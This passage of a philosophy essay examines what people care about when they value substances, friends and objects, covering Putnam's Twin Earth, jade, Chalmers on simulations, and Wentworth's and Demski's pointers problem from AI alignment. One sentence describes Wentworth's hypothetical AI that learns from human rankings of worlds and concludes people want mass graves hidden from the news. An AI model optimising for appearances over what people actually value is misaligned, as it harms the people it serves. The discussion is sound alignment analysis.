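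People's willingness to accept correction is a different kind of evidence for this view. Burge's patient gave up his belief that he had arthritis in his thigh when his doctor corrected him, which suggests that he had been trying to think about the disease the doctor meant all along. If he had only his own notion of arthritis, as Segal and other critics hold, that notion covered the ailment in his thigh, and he could have told the doctor that he still had exactly what he was afraid of.

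Burge accepts that some mistakes are too large for this treatment. A person who says she had "orangutans" for breakfast, believing the word names a fruit drink, was not thinking about apes. Wikforss objects that Burge has no principled way to draw the line, because this speaker would accept correction too. However, she would drop the word and still believe that she had a fruit drink, while the patient keeps the word and gives up his belief. This difference gives the externalist at least a rough test, which also works for desires. A buyer who learns that her ring is brass does not say that she meant brass by "gold".

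Another objection, made by Jerry Fodor and McGinn, is that the hidden difference between the liquids is irrelevant to explaining behavior. Oscar and his counterpart both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and a psychologist would explain their movements in the same way. An externalist who is interested in caring can accept most of this. Two people in different towns may dial the same local number, one hoping to reach her sister and the other his dentist. Their fingers move in the same way, but each succeeds only if the right person answers. Similarly, whether Oscar gets what he wants depends on the liquid, even if it plays no part in moving his arm.

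Externalism also appears to threaten people's knowledge of their own desires. Paul Boghossian imagined someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. If her word "water" gradually comes to refer to XYZ, then what she wants has changed and she cannot tell. Burge replied that when she thinks "I want water", the thought about her desire uses the same concept as the desire itself, so the two cannot be about different liquids. On this account, she still knows that she wants water, but like anyone in 1750, she cannot work out which of the two liquids that is just by thinking about it.

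### Which kind?

Every sample belongs to many kinds. A gold ring is a sample of gold, but also of metal and of matter, and it is a piece of jewelry. Most gold rings are also alloys. An 18-karat ring is one-quarter other metals, such as copper or silver. If "gold" refers to the kind that such rings belong to, something has to determine which of these kinds it refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because the question is whether people named their samples as gold, as metal or as something else. Contact with the samples cannot settle this, because anyone who touches the gold also touches the metal.

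Eddy Zemach and D. H. Mellor raised related objections soon after Putnam's article appeared. Zemach doubted that pointing at a liquid in 1750 could have singled out H2O. Mellor argued that people choose specimens to fit what they already know, so the specimens can hardly determine what the word means.

The externalist replies in part that people who point at a sample mean "this liquid" or "this metal", not just "this". Putnam built such markers into his account. The marker "metal" excludes jewelry but still leaves both gold and metal in general. The externalist can choose between those with an idea from Putnam (1970). *Is Semantics Possible?* describes natural kinds as classes of explanatory importance, in which deep mechanisms hold the usual features together or even explain them. Being gold explains why a ring is shiny, yellow and so heavy for its size, while being a metal helps to explain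 only the shine. On this reply, "gold" refers to the kind that explains the features by which people pick out their samples.

Some philosophers go further with hybrid theories, on which contact with a sample fixes a word's reference only if the speaker also has some true and informative description of the kind. On any of these replies, the speaker's own thoughts contribute something to reference. That does little harm to the view that people care about what a thing is. The ring buyer's thoughts contribute a question, roughly "What is this heavy yellow metal?", and the answer depends on the metal itself, though she may never learn it.

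Internalists can say much the same. Wikforss observes that ordinary speakers already believe that some kinds have a single underlying nature, and that this belief can be part of the description they associate with a word. A buyer could then want "whatever has the nature that makes these rings yellow and heavy". Philosophers would still disagree about whether meanings are in the head, but on both accounts the buyer wants something with a certain nature and does not need to know what that nature is.

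### Jade and impure water

People use the word "jade" for two different minerals. Jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminum, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Both have the texture people prize. If wanting jade meant wanting a single substance with a particular hidden composition, nobody who wanted jade would have wanted anything that exists, which is absurd.

Putnam discussed jade himself and did not regard it as a counterexample, because his rule allows for such cases. If the samples turn out to have two hidden structures, there are two kinds of the thing. If they have no hidden structure in common, or so many that structure becomes irrelevant, superficial features determine what belongs to the kind. Among diseases, tuberculosis turned out to have one underlying cause, while the typical cases of some others have only their symptoms in common.

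Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, calls such fallbacks "default conditionals". If water turns out to have a single composition, "water" applies only to things with that composition. If every ocean and river turns out to have a different composition, "water" applies to anything that looks and behaves enough like water. Another conditional can cover the discovery that there was never any water. The speaker's unspoken intentions determine all the conditionals, and her surroundings determine which one applies. Korman believes that people can discover these conditionals by consulting their intuitions about cases. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, by contrast, think that if scientists turned out to be wrong about what water is, people would have to decide what the word applied to.

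This has the odd consequence that people may not know what would satisfy their own desires. A jade collector and a gold collector may have felt that they wanted the same sort of thing, a certain stone and a certain metal. Jade turned out to be two minerals, either of which could satisfy the first collector, while gold turned out to be a single element. Neither collector could have known this in advance. But ordinary desires can be like this too. A reader who wants to meet the author of a novel may discover that two people wrote it under one name. She would probably be glad to meet either, and it would be strange to say she had never wanted anything.

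Wikforss raises a harder question about jade. If people can discover that jade is two minerals, why shouldn't the visitors to Twin Earth conclude that water is two liquids? Putnam said that this would have been the right conclusion if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth. Wikforss finds it arbitrary to count only what is on Earth. The externalist can answer that the relevant samples are the ones people had dealt with when they formed the word and the desire, whatever planet those samples were on. Nobody on Earth had dealt with XYZ.

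Water is a harder case than jade. Putnam joked that the liquid in Lake Michigan was "only dubiously water" by 1950, and he allowed that "water" may mean the pure chemical in one context and the contents of the lake in another. But even the purest water is not just H2O molecules, because some of them are always breaking up and recombining into charged particles. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, concedes that water is so varied at the molecular level that "water is H2O" seems false on some readings. He suggests that water is either single H2O molecules or the substance that forms when they interact. Joyce Havstad replies that this definition is too broad, since a nuclear reaction among the molecules could in principle produce neon and fluorine, which would then count as water.

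Needham (2000) argues that the variety at the small scale forms a unity only in relation to a substance that chemists have already identified at the large scale, for instance by its thermodynamic behavior. If so, water's behavior helps determine what water is. Weisberg, in *Water is not H2O*, points out that externalists have often assumed that everyday kinds and scientific kinds correspond. Externalists need this correspondence because it would allow chemists to discover which things an ordinary word applies to.

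Joseph LaPorte imagines a planet whose ocean consists of heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. He concludes that people on Earth did not discover that water is H2O. Massimi (2012) disputes his account in *Dwatery ocean*.

An externalist can make two points in reply. First, gold is a much clearer case than water. Hendry argues that atomic number determines what the names of elements refer to, so a desire for gold has about as sharp a boundary as anything in chemistry. Second, a blurred boundary still excludes some things. There may be no exact amount of salt or heavy hydrogen at which a glass of water stops being a glass of water, but a glass of gin clearly isn't one. People treat impurity in gold the same way. A bride accepts 18-karat gold and rejects gilded brass. Her desire concerns gold's nature, though it would be wrong to describe it as a desire for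 "pure element 79".

### Externalism without essences

Kripke held that a substance has an essence, so if water is H2O, nothing in any possible world could be water without being H2O. In 1975 Putnam said that he and Kripke were making the same point, but he later changed his mind, as McDowell recounts. By 1980 Putnam thought Kripke's claim far too strong. He thought that if some possible world contained a similar liquid whose molecules had twenty hydrogen atoms and ten oxygen atoms, people would call it water. Ten years later he wrote that it made "no sense at all" to ask for the necessary and sufficient condition for being water in every possible world.

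Putnam kept a more modest idea, that two samples are the same substance if they obey the same laws of nature, and that composition matters because it explains which laws they obey. On this view, water still has an essence in a sense, but only because people have long intended to count as water only liquids whose composition matches that of the standard examples. He had allowed for other intentions even in 1975, when he wrote that someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he held that whether to treat the Twin Earth word as the same word depends on why one is translating it.

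McDowell argues that without essences Putnam can no longer defend his verdict on Twin Earth. He draws on the philosopher Erik Curiel, who points out that physicists can calculate many of water's properties, including its viscosity and specific heat, from its molecular makeup. If a different compound had all the same properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. On Putnam's later view, composition is important only because it explains behavior. The discovery of XYZ would cast doubt on whether it does, so scientists would lose their reason for saying XYZ was not water. McDowell thinks there may be no fact about what they should say.

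An externalist can reply by giving up XYZ and keeping the other examples. Fool's gold, gilded brass and Archimedes' piece of metal are consistent with chemistry, and buyers might actually meet them. In each case, composition explains why the impostor behaves differently under some test. But giving up XYZ weakens the case for saying that people care about what a thing is and not about what it does, because Twin Earth was the only example where the nature differed and the behavior did not. In the remaining examples, a different nature always brings some difference in behavior, so a preference for real gold could simply be a preference for everything that gold does, including what nobody has tested yet.

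McDowell also denies that science has a single notion of "the same substance". In the theory of fluid flow, any liquid with the right density, viscosity and so on is the same fluid as water, but ice is not. Chemists class ice with water. In particle physics it may be impossible even to say what water is. Nothing guarantees, then, that an old word will have the same referent after a change of theory, which is what Putnam had most wanted from externalism. An externalist without essences can still hold that people's surroundings help to determine what they are talking about, but not that their surroundings settle every future case. (The alternative is to keep the essences. Hendry still defends a version of that view, with a more varied account of what counts as structure.)

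The weaker externalism is enough for a mild ontology shift. When chemists learned about protons, they could reasonably say that earlier buyers of gold had wanted element 79 all along, because those buyers had been asking what their yellow metal was, and "element 79" was a good answer. For a more radical shift, the answer depends on which question the person was asking. For example, a thirsty hiker, an ice sculptor and an engineer whose reactor runs on heavy water all want water, but a chemist would need to know what each of them wanted it for to say which substitutes they would accept.

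## The view that people care about what a thing does

A thirsty hiker would be happy with any liquid that quenched her thirst and didn't harm her. Most caring is like this, according to the view that people care about what a thing does. A thing's makeup matters only because it produces the behavior people care about, so anything else that behaves the same way is just as good.

### Glad of a drink that is not water

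Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, imagines a traveler dying for water in an alien desert who comes to an oasis. The pool is clear, tasteless and safe to drink, but it consists of XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth that resembles water and has a different formula. Papineau finds it absurd to suppose that the traveler would turn it down for that reason. On his view, "our moral and prudential concerns focus on the roles, not the realizers". (A realizer is whatever fills a role, as H2O fills the role of water on Earth.)

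The traveler can agree with Putnam about the word "water" and drink anyway:

1. If Putnam is right, "water" refers only to H2O, so there is no water in the pool.
2. The traveler can know this and accept it.
3. She is still just as glad of the pool as she would be of a pool of H2O.
4. So what the word refers to does not settle what she values.

Externalists about words can accept all four steps, because the argument is only against treating a theory of what people are talking about as a theory of what they care about.

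Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, applies externalist thought experiments to desires. He imagines himself as Boghossian's traveler, who moves to Twin Earth without noticing, and adds a bottle of water from home to the story. Some externalists hold that his concept of water would eventually give way to a concept of XYZ, the liquid that passes for water on Twin Earth. If so, a drink from the old bottle would not satisfy his desire for "water", and he would need another glass from the local tap. Woodling thinks this is plainly wrong. Other externalists would let him keep the old concept alongside the new one. That avoids the second glass, but Woodling points out that Putnam's original story then has too little detail to show what anyone's thoughts are about.

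He treats Burge's patient in the same way. The man wants the arthritis in his thigh to go away. Strictly, nothing could satisfy that desire, because arthritis cannot occur in a thigh. But if the pain stops, the man will believe he got what he wanted, even after his doctor has corrected his use of "arthritis".

An externalist can reply that there are two desires in each case, and that the drink satisfies the desire to quench a thirst but not the desire for water. Woodling answers by asking whether the person, once told all the facts, would take back his belief that his desire was satisfied. The man with the bottle won't, but a man who buys his wife what he thinks is a diamond necklace will take it back when he learns that the stones are cubic zirconia.

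"Diamond" and "water" both name substances, and externalists explain their reference in much the same way. Yet the husband cares what the diamond is made of, while the traveler does not care what the water is made of. This is good evidence that the difference comes from what people want the things for, but it is weaker evidence for the role view in general. The husband appears to be a counterexample to that view, and nobody would expect the traveler to care about water's chemistry, because she wants it only to stay alive.

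### Defining a thing by its role

The philosopher David Lewis worked out what it is to define something by its role. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he illustrates the method with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but by the end everyone understands that they refer to whichever three people did all this.

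We can write the whole story as T[X, Y, Z]. If we replace the names with variables, we get T[*x*, *y*, *z*], which contains only words that the audience already knew. We then define X, Y and Z as the only three people of whom T[*x*, *y*, *z*] is true. If the audience later learns that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, it follows by logic alone that X is Plum.

Gold would work the same way. Suppose "gold" means the metal that is yellow, heavy, slow to tarnish and so on, and chemists find that element 79 is the only metal that fits. It follows that gold is element 79, and nobody has to decide to identify the two. Lewis's earlier paper *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) defends this method against the common view that scientists usually cannot define new terms using old ones.

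The detective may get a detail wrong, such as when Y went to the attic. Lewis therefore lets the names refer to whoever best fits the story, provided they fit it closely enough. In the same way, people who believe some false things about gold can still pick it out by its role. If nobody fits closely enough, the names refer to nothing, as with the ghost by the fire. Lewis was inclined to say the same if two sets of people fit equally well. This makes jade a difficult case, since two minerals fit what people knew about it.

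### Caring about the filler or about the job

The role view has two versions, which differ in much the same way as the two readings of Harry's wish to meet the mayor of Kenai. On the first, people value the particular thing that fills the role. Element 79 fills the role of gold, so a ring buyer of this kind wants element 79 and objects to an impostor. This version is hardly a rival to the view that people care about what a thing is, because the role only helps the buyer find the thing. On the second version, people value having the role filled, whatever fills it. They would lose nothing by getting a perfect substitute, but would have no use for gold that stopped behaving like gold. Jade is not a problem for this version either, because both minerals do what people want jade to do.

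Lewis's definitions name the thing that fills the role, so they suit the first version better. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis holds that mental states are "contingently identical" to neural states. Pain is in fact some brain state, but a different state could have filled its role. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers calls this kind of view realizer functionalism and contrasts it with role functionalism, which identifies a property with the role itself.

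Papineau describes two options much like the rules that Putnam chose between, and a third on which "water" refers to the role itself. He thinks the choice among them is a matter of local usage and need not concern a chemist, who has discovered that H2O fills the role in any case. The choice matters more to someone deciding whether to accept a substitute.

### What the speaker grasps and what the world supplies

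Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have developed an account on which a word's meaning has two parts. One part is what a competent speaker grasps without doing any chemistry. For "water", this is roughly the role of being the clear, drinkable liquid around here that fills the lakes and falls as rain. The other part depends on what plays that role in the actual world, which is H2O. This account allows a role theorist to accept nearly everything Putnam says about reference. Nimtz (2004) sets it out and then criticizes it in *Two-Dimensionalism and Natural Kind Terms*.

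The two parts give different answers about XYZ because there are two ways to think about a world where XYZ fills the lakes. Someone can suppose that she lives in that world and the chemists have been wrong, in which case water is XYZ. Or she can assume that her own lakes contain H2O and think of the other world as a way things might have been, in which case XYZ is not water.

| What "water" refers to | A world where H2O fills the lakes | A world where XYZ fills the lakes |
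|---|---|---|
| If that world turns out to be our own | H2O | XYZ |
| If that world is only a way things might have been | H2O | H2O, if there is any there |

Formally, each part is a function that takes a possible world and returns whatever the word applies to there. The first row shows the "primary intension" and the second row the "secondary intension". For the primary intension, each world is also marked with the speaker's place and time, so that "around here" refers to a particular place.

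A role theorist can say that desires follow the first row, and Jackson's *Narrow Content and Representation* gives a reason to think that beliefs do. Jackson imagines hearing a man talk on the phone in the next room. The man is Fred, but Jackson's belief that a man is on the phone would be just as true if it were someone else. People's beliefs about water before the chemist Lavoisier were much the same. For those beliefs to be true, there had to be a liquid of a certain sort, but it did not have to be H2O. If desires work the same way, a woman in 1750 and her counterpart on Twin Earth wanted the same thing.

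But Jackson, like Wikforss, allows that a speaker may grasp the idea of an underlying nature as well as surface features. The two-part account does not determine which of these the speaker should go by, so it is compatible with the role view but does not support it over its rival.

Nimtz doubts that people grasp such a role at all. He says that if XYZ had always filled our lakes, "water" would refer to XYZ, and the simplest explanation is that the word would have had a different meaning. Jackson's best answer concerns an expedition to find Atlantis. Someone asks the leader how she will recognize the lost city, and she replies that she doesn't need to say, because philosophers have refuted the description theory of names. Jackson finds this reply bizarre, because the leader must have some features in mind if she is to sail south instead of north. He is surely right that a search needs features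 to go by, but those features may only be signs of what the searcher is after, as footprints are when a detective follows them to find a suspect.

### Concepts with no hidden kind behind them

In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, Segal argues that psychologists don't need hidden reference to explain how ordinary people deal with substances and species, but he thinks names are different. In his example, an archaeologist, Lara, reads about an Egyptian priestess, Nefertoti, and after long research finds her remains. It would be very surprising if the remains belonged to the person Lara had been thinking about only by coincidence, so what her thoughts refer to helps explain her success.

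He doubts that anything similar holds for gold or tigers. People keep track of individuals well, but before the relevant science existed, they were often bad at telling which samples belonged to the same natural kind. That is why Archimedes made history when he learned to distinguish gold from fool's gold. People's interests in kinds also vary, and often have little to do with the divisions scientists draw. Ordinary speakers tend to ignore those divisions, and still call civet cats "cats" although civets do not belong to the cat family.

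Segal suggests that these are "motley" concepts, which group things by features people know about, or by something about how people think, rather than by a hidden essence. One dictionary, for example, counts a palm as a tree because it has a tall, usually single stem. A psychologist who knows which features a person uses can predict what that person will pick, whatever the samples are made of.

Segal and the anthropologist Scott Atran put a version of Twin Earth to Maya people in Yucatán. They asked whether birds in a faraway land that look, move and sound exactly like the local chachalacas, but have different ancestors, are chachalacas. Twenty people said yes, 17 said no and four said maybe. Segal thinks this favors his view, because Putnam's account predicts that people would not say yes, though he admits that the pilot study is not conclusive. The split is so even that it may show only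 that people disagree, or that they understood the question differently. Segal also reports a contrary finding by Atran, that people who live close to nature generally believe each plant or animal inherits an inner essence from its parents.

Even if Segal is right, the externalist's reply to Fodor and McGinn still applies. What explains why a customer reaches for a nugget may be different from what would satisfy her.

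### A swap test

One way to find out whether a person cares about role or nature is to ask what she would pay to undo a change in makeup:

1. Overnight, change what the thing is made of and leave everything it does the same.
2. Tell the owner, and convince her that its behavior will never differ.
3. Ask for the most she would pay to have the change undone. Call this *U*.
4. Ask for the most she would have paid to get the original back if it had simply vanished. Call this *V*.

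The ratio *U*/*V* roughly measures how much of her attachment depends on makeup. A ratio of 0 means she cares only about the role, and a ratio of 1 means the altered thing is worthless to her. The test has to rule out concern for resale value and doubts about the guarantee. Papineau gives a reason for such doubts in another context. Someone who uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel can understand its quirks better if she knows that it began as a bicycle. A thing's makeup is likewise evidence of what it will do next, so someone may pay to restore a familiar material only to guard against unexpected behavior.

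The results below are guesses, not survey findings. For drinking water, *V* is enormous, because people die without it, and *U* is close to nothing. If XYZ came out of every tap and was just as wholesome, most people would grumble at the news and put the kettle on. (Someone who needed water for a religious rite might pay more.)

Suppose a bicycle's steel frame were replaced with an unknown alloy of the same weight, stiffness and durability. Lawson's non-experts, many of whom could not say where the chain goes, probably wouldn't pay to have the steel back. A collector might, but most riders seem to care about what a bicycle does, which fits the role view.

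With a friend, the answer depends on what has changed. Papineau discusses a case from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in which surgeons use silicon implants to replace parts of the brain in patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. If the implants restored the beliefs perfectly, it would be absurd for a patient to complain about where the implants came from, even if one had formed by chance overnight from molecules drifting around the laboratory. Her friends would presumably be relieved. If the operation instead preserved her behavior but ended her inner life, they would do almost anything to undo it.

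### If tables were made of computation

The most ambitious defense of the idea that makeup matters little comes from the possibility that everything has a different makeup from the one people suppose. In the film *The Matrix*, machines feed people's brains the experiences of a simulated world. The usual conclusion is that these people are massively deceived. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has lived in such a simulation all her life has mostly true beliefs. To suppose that she is in one, he says, is to suppose three things:

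- Computation underlies physical processes, just as physical processes underlie chemistry.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Her mind is outside physical space and time too, but interacts with things inside it.

Many religious people already believe something like the second, and Descartes believed something like the third. None of the three implies that there are no tables. If computation underlies physics, tables are made of particles, which are made of bits. People would have learned something surprising about tables, much as they did from quantum mechanics.

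Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulated table is not a table. First, any computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics could turn out to be what underlies physics. Second, if a computation could underlie physics, it does not matter what runs it or whether someone designed it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must be connected to people's experiences in the right way.

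In later work, Chalmers responds to critics of the idea that space is whatever plays the role of space. Terence Horgan objects that people are directly acquainted with spatial properties, which things in a simulation would not have. Chalmers compares this to color, arguing that apples are red even though they lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have. Christopher Peacocke objects that musical pitch could play part of the role of space without being spatial, for example if sounds affected only other sounds of similar pitch. Chalmers answers that if pitch had also been causing our experiences of location all along, we would conclude that one dimension of space partly consists of pitch.

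If Chalmers is right, a woman who learned that she had always lived in a simulation would still have her table and her gold ring. That is reassuring about even a very large ontology shift. But it supports the role view less than it may seem to, because an externalist can say the same. All the gold anyone had ever handled would have been made of bits, so the word "gold" would have referred to something made of bits.

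The two views give different answers about someone who entered the simulation yesterday. Chalmers says that if she seems to be in a casino in Las Vegas, her belief that she is there is false, because her idea of Las Vegas comes from the outside world where she spent her life. Someone who has always lived in the simulation might have the same experiences, and that person's belief would be true. What her thoughts are about therefore depends on her past as well as on how things behave now.

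Chalmers is more cautious about value. He is tempted to think that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one if the two worlds have the same structure and contain corresponding minds. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives among actors on a giant set. His tables are ordinary tables, but Chalmers thinks that discovering you had lived this way would be worse than discovering you had always lived in a simulation, and that people who learned they were in Truman's position might well go insane.

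### Which behavior counts

So far "behavior" has meant different things in different cases. On the narrowest definition, it is what the person can notice. A role theorist who used this definition would have to say that the husband loses nothing if his wife's diamonds are cubic zirconia, as long as neither of them can tell. The husband and Putnam's ring wearers disagree.

A wider definition of behavior counts whatever anyone could detect. Gilded brass then no longer passes as gold, because an assayer can expose it, and this is much closer to how people treat jewelry. However, the result depends on which instruments the assayer may use. If only today's instruments count, a fake is good enough until somebody improves the tests, which is the kind of result Putnam rejected in the case of Archimedes. If any possible instrument counts, almost every difference in makeup is also a difference in behavior.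 Even XYZ behaves differently from water in a chemist's apparatus, which is how Putnam's visitors discover it.

The widest definition of behavior includes every causal effect, and Segal's reply to Jerry Fodor suggests how much that covers. Fodor proposed calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" whenever a certain coin of his was heads up. He thought that being an H-particle obviously made no difference to what a particle could cause. Segal replies that someone could build a machine that detects a particle, checks the coin and sorts the particle accordingly. Similarly, a machine with good records could sort wedding rings by who had worn them. If behavior includes effects on every possible detector, then a thing's makeup and even its history are part of what it does, and the role view no longer excludes anything.

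So the more we count as "behavior", the less a thing's role differs from its nature. The view is most plausible between the narrowest and broadest readings, where the relevant behavior is whatever the person wants the thing for. That works for the traveler and the cyclist, but it is harder to extend to the husband. A role theorist could say that he wants a gift that will never embarrass him. But then he should be happy with fake diamonds if he could be certain that nobody would ever find out, and many husbands would not be.

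### An actor in a friend's place

Suppose a flawless actor replaces someone's closest friend. The actor looks like her, laughs at the same jokes and brings the right flowers when that person is in the hospital, but feels nothing for them. Almost everyone in that position would say they had lost their friend, even though they would have lost nothing if only outward behavior mattered.

The best reply is that a friend's inner life is part of her role. Lewis defines a mental state's role to include its causal links to other mental states, as well as to what a person perceives and does. Grief, for example, comes from the belief that one has lost something, and it brings memories and changes what one wants. The actor has different states, such as a memory of his lines and a wish to be convincing, so he doesn't fill the friend's role, however well he performs.

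This reply saves the role view but changes it. A friend's inner life is part of her underlying nature, so the role theorist now counts part of that nature as part of the role. The revised view keeps only the original claim that the inner life would be just as good in silicon as in neurons. That claim is still substantial, and the case of the implants supports it.

Whether even this is enough depends on what consciousness is. Chalmers holds that it cannot be analyzed in terms of function. If he is right, it is at least conceivable that a "zombie" friend could have states with all the right causal links and feel nothing. Helton, in *The simulation hypothesis, social knowledge, and a meaningful life*, compares the value of knowledge about other people with that of other knowledge. According to Chalmers, she argues that for most people, knowledge about others is so valuable that a simulation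 full of mindless companions would be a very bad place to live. He agrees that it would be bad, but thinks that knowledge is not the main issue. In his view, someone who believed for no good reason that her friends had minds, and happened to be right, would be only a little worse off than someone who knew it, but it would be terrible if her friends had no minds. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the role view on which a zombie would fill the role.

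Wanting a friend also differs from wanting a particular friend. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if a speaker and her twin could use it for different things without relying on anyone else's usage. "Water" is Twin-Earthable and "zero" is not. In his paper on the Matrix, he treats "friend" as not Twin-Earthable, so a person in a simulation can truly be said to have friends. A lonely newcomer to Twin Earth could find a friend there, and it would not matter what her new friend was made of. But if she had left her best friend Mary at home and met Mary's exact twin, she would be wrong to say "That's Mary". Segal thinks this is obvious to just about everybody, although the twin would have the same jokes, kindness and inner life.

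## The view that such caring is defined only within a person's own world model

The two views so far disagree about whether a thing's nature or its role matters to the person who values it, but both assume that the thing exists in the world. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want), does not assume this. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that a person's values have their meaning within her own model of the world and may have no meaning outside it.

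### Wanting things to be so

Wentworth models a person as someone who maximizes expected utility. The model has three parts:

1. A causal network, which is a set of variables *X*₁, *X*₂, … with arrows from causes to effects. This is her world model.
2. A utility function *u*(*X*), which gives a number to every possible state of those variables.
3. A rule for choosing. She takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)], where "do(*a*)" means that she works out what the action would cause.

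Most of the variables are *latent*, meaning she infers them and never observes them directly. Her eyes register light, and she infers a tree. Atoms are latent too, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables, because she cares about trees and people, not the light that reaches her eyes.

Suppose a man's utility is 1 if his sister is happy and 0 if she isn't. Before he sees her, he thinks the two are equally likely. She smiles 90% of the time when she is happy and 30% of the time when she isn't. If he sees her smile, his probability that she is happy rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, so his expected utility is 0.75. His actual utility is either 1 or 0, and he may never find out which. Suppose instead that someone secretly orders her to smile. His estimate still rises to 0.75, but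 she is no more likely to be happy than before, and he wants her to be happy, not just to look happy to him.

In a grimmer example from Wentworth, an AI tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves, which they mostly see in news reports. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

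People also care about strangers they will never hear of. A model can cover such people without listing them, just as a short computer program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries that someone asks for. A person also doesn't have to evaluate the whole world to make a choice. If total utility is the sum *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + … and a decision affects only *X*₃, she only has to compare *f*(*X*₃) under each option. As a result, we can't tell from her choices how much she values things they never affect. In a later note on the post, Wentworth describes customers who pay to have their names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If somebody removed the plaque at the last minute, the customers might never know, but they still would not have got what they paid for.

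Defining values in terms of experience would be simpler. De Blanc points out that the set of possible perceptions stays the same when an agent changes its ontology, so a goal defined over perceptions avoids the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximize the numbers in its reward channel, works this way. But if the brother's values worked this way, he would have no reason to object when his sister smiled under orders.

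### Why Wentworth speaks of a type error

Wentworth also claims that the inputs to people's values are high-level things such as trees, cars and other people. They can't be complete descriptions of the physical world, because people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. But a person's model may be wrong about which high-level things exist. If Wentworth valued the happiness of ghosts, he would want them to be happy, not just to believe that they were. He asks what an AI trying to help him should do if there are no ghosts.

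Each claim is plausible, but they are hard to combine. If people want things to actually be a certain way, then whether they get what they want depends on the world. But it isn't clear how it could depend on the world if the inputs to their values are parts of their own models.

In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word given to a square root function. A person's utility function takes states of the variables in her world model, such as "my sister is happy". The physical world is not a state of those variables, so someone has to translate it into one first. This is why Wentworth calls it a type error to talk about his values "actually being satisfied". The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what it means for them to correspond. People rarely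 notice the problem because their latent variables feel to them like things in the world.

His position is less drastic than the phrase "type error" suggests, because he thinks the concept of a tree points to a pattern in the world. Even an alien with a very different model could recognize this pattern, since anyone who examines one tree probably learns something about others. The concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably don't point to any such pattern.

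This makes it hard to help someone. A helper who uses the person's own model will make bad predictions wherever it is wrong, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values. However, a reviewer of the post observes that real people don't have fixed models. They expect to learn, so their values may already cover more than one model of the world.

### When there are no ghosts

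The ghost example is also less of a puzzle than it first appears. "I want ghosts to be happy" has at least two readings:

- For every *x*, if *x* is a ghost, then *x* is happy.
- There is an *x* such that *x* is a ghost and *x* is happy.

In a world without ghosts, the first is trivially true and the second is false, so the desire has a definite outcome either way. There is no type error yet, because "there are no ghosts" is a possible state of the believer's own model.

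Abram Demski (2021), in a follow-up that is also called *The Pointers Problem*, sees that many readers will react like this, since nobody needs to worry about the sadness of ghosts that do not exist. He therefore makes the example harder. In his version, nearly everyone in a community tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and this is how they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives. Even so, there would be no great difficulty if a believer's mind already settled how she would respond to the news, because a good enough helper could work out her response. The difficulty is greatest if she would not trust that response herself. Demski lists three ways she might react:

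- She gives up the explanations and keeps the values, so she still thinks it is wrong to lie.
- She gives up everything she had justified by ghosts and keeps the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (except the ceremonial kind).
- She tries to work out what she would have come to value anyway and where the belief in ghosts distorted her values.

Nothing in her present values tells her which to choose. Demski thinks she would need philosophical help.

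"Ghost" is an empty kind term, like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Externalists explain what "gold" refers to by pointing to samples, but nobody ever had a sample of a ghost or of phlogiston. Experts can't settle what "ghost" refers to either, because a supposed expert, such as the village priest, is as mistaken as everyone else. Yet looking for ghosts is different from looking for phlogiston, just as hunting unicorns, in Quine's example, is different from hunting griffins. The difference seems to come from how people think of these things. This is good evidence that some desires get their content from a person's world model. It doesn't show that the desire for gold does, because that desire can be about actual gold.

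Demski's other example, depression, is harder than ghosts because it isn't clear whether the thing people have in mind exists. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden state that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that strengthen one another. If there are five symptoms, the first view includes a sixth variable that causes them, while the second includes only the five and the links between them. Someone who believes in the sixth variable believes in an extra fact, which could in principle have been different while the symptoms stayed the same. If she wants her brother's depression to end and there is no sixth variable, she has to decide which states of the five symptoms would count as its end.

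She might rely on someone who understands the symptoms better than she does. Demski describes a psychiatrist with a research doctorate, a sound grasp of philosophy and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone was. He thinks an AI could earn similar trust if, by people's own standards, its judgments tracked the things they care about. But people partly decide those standards themselves when there may be no hidden state for the judgments to be right about.

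### Crises in human beings

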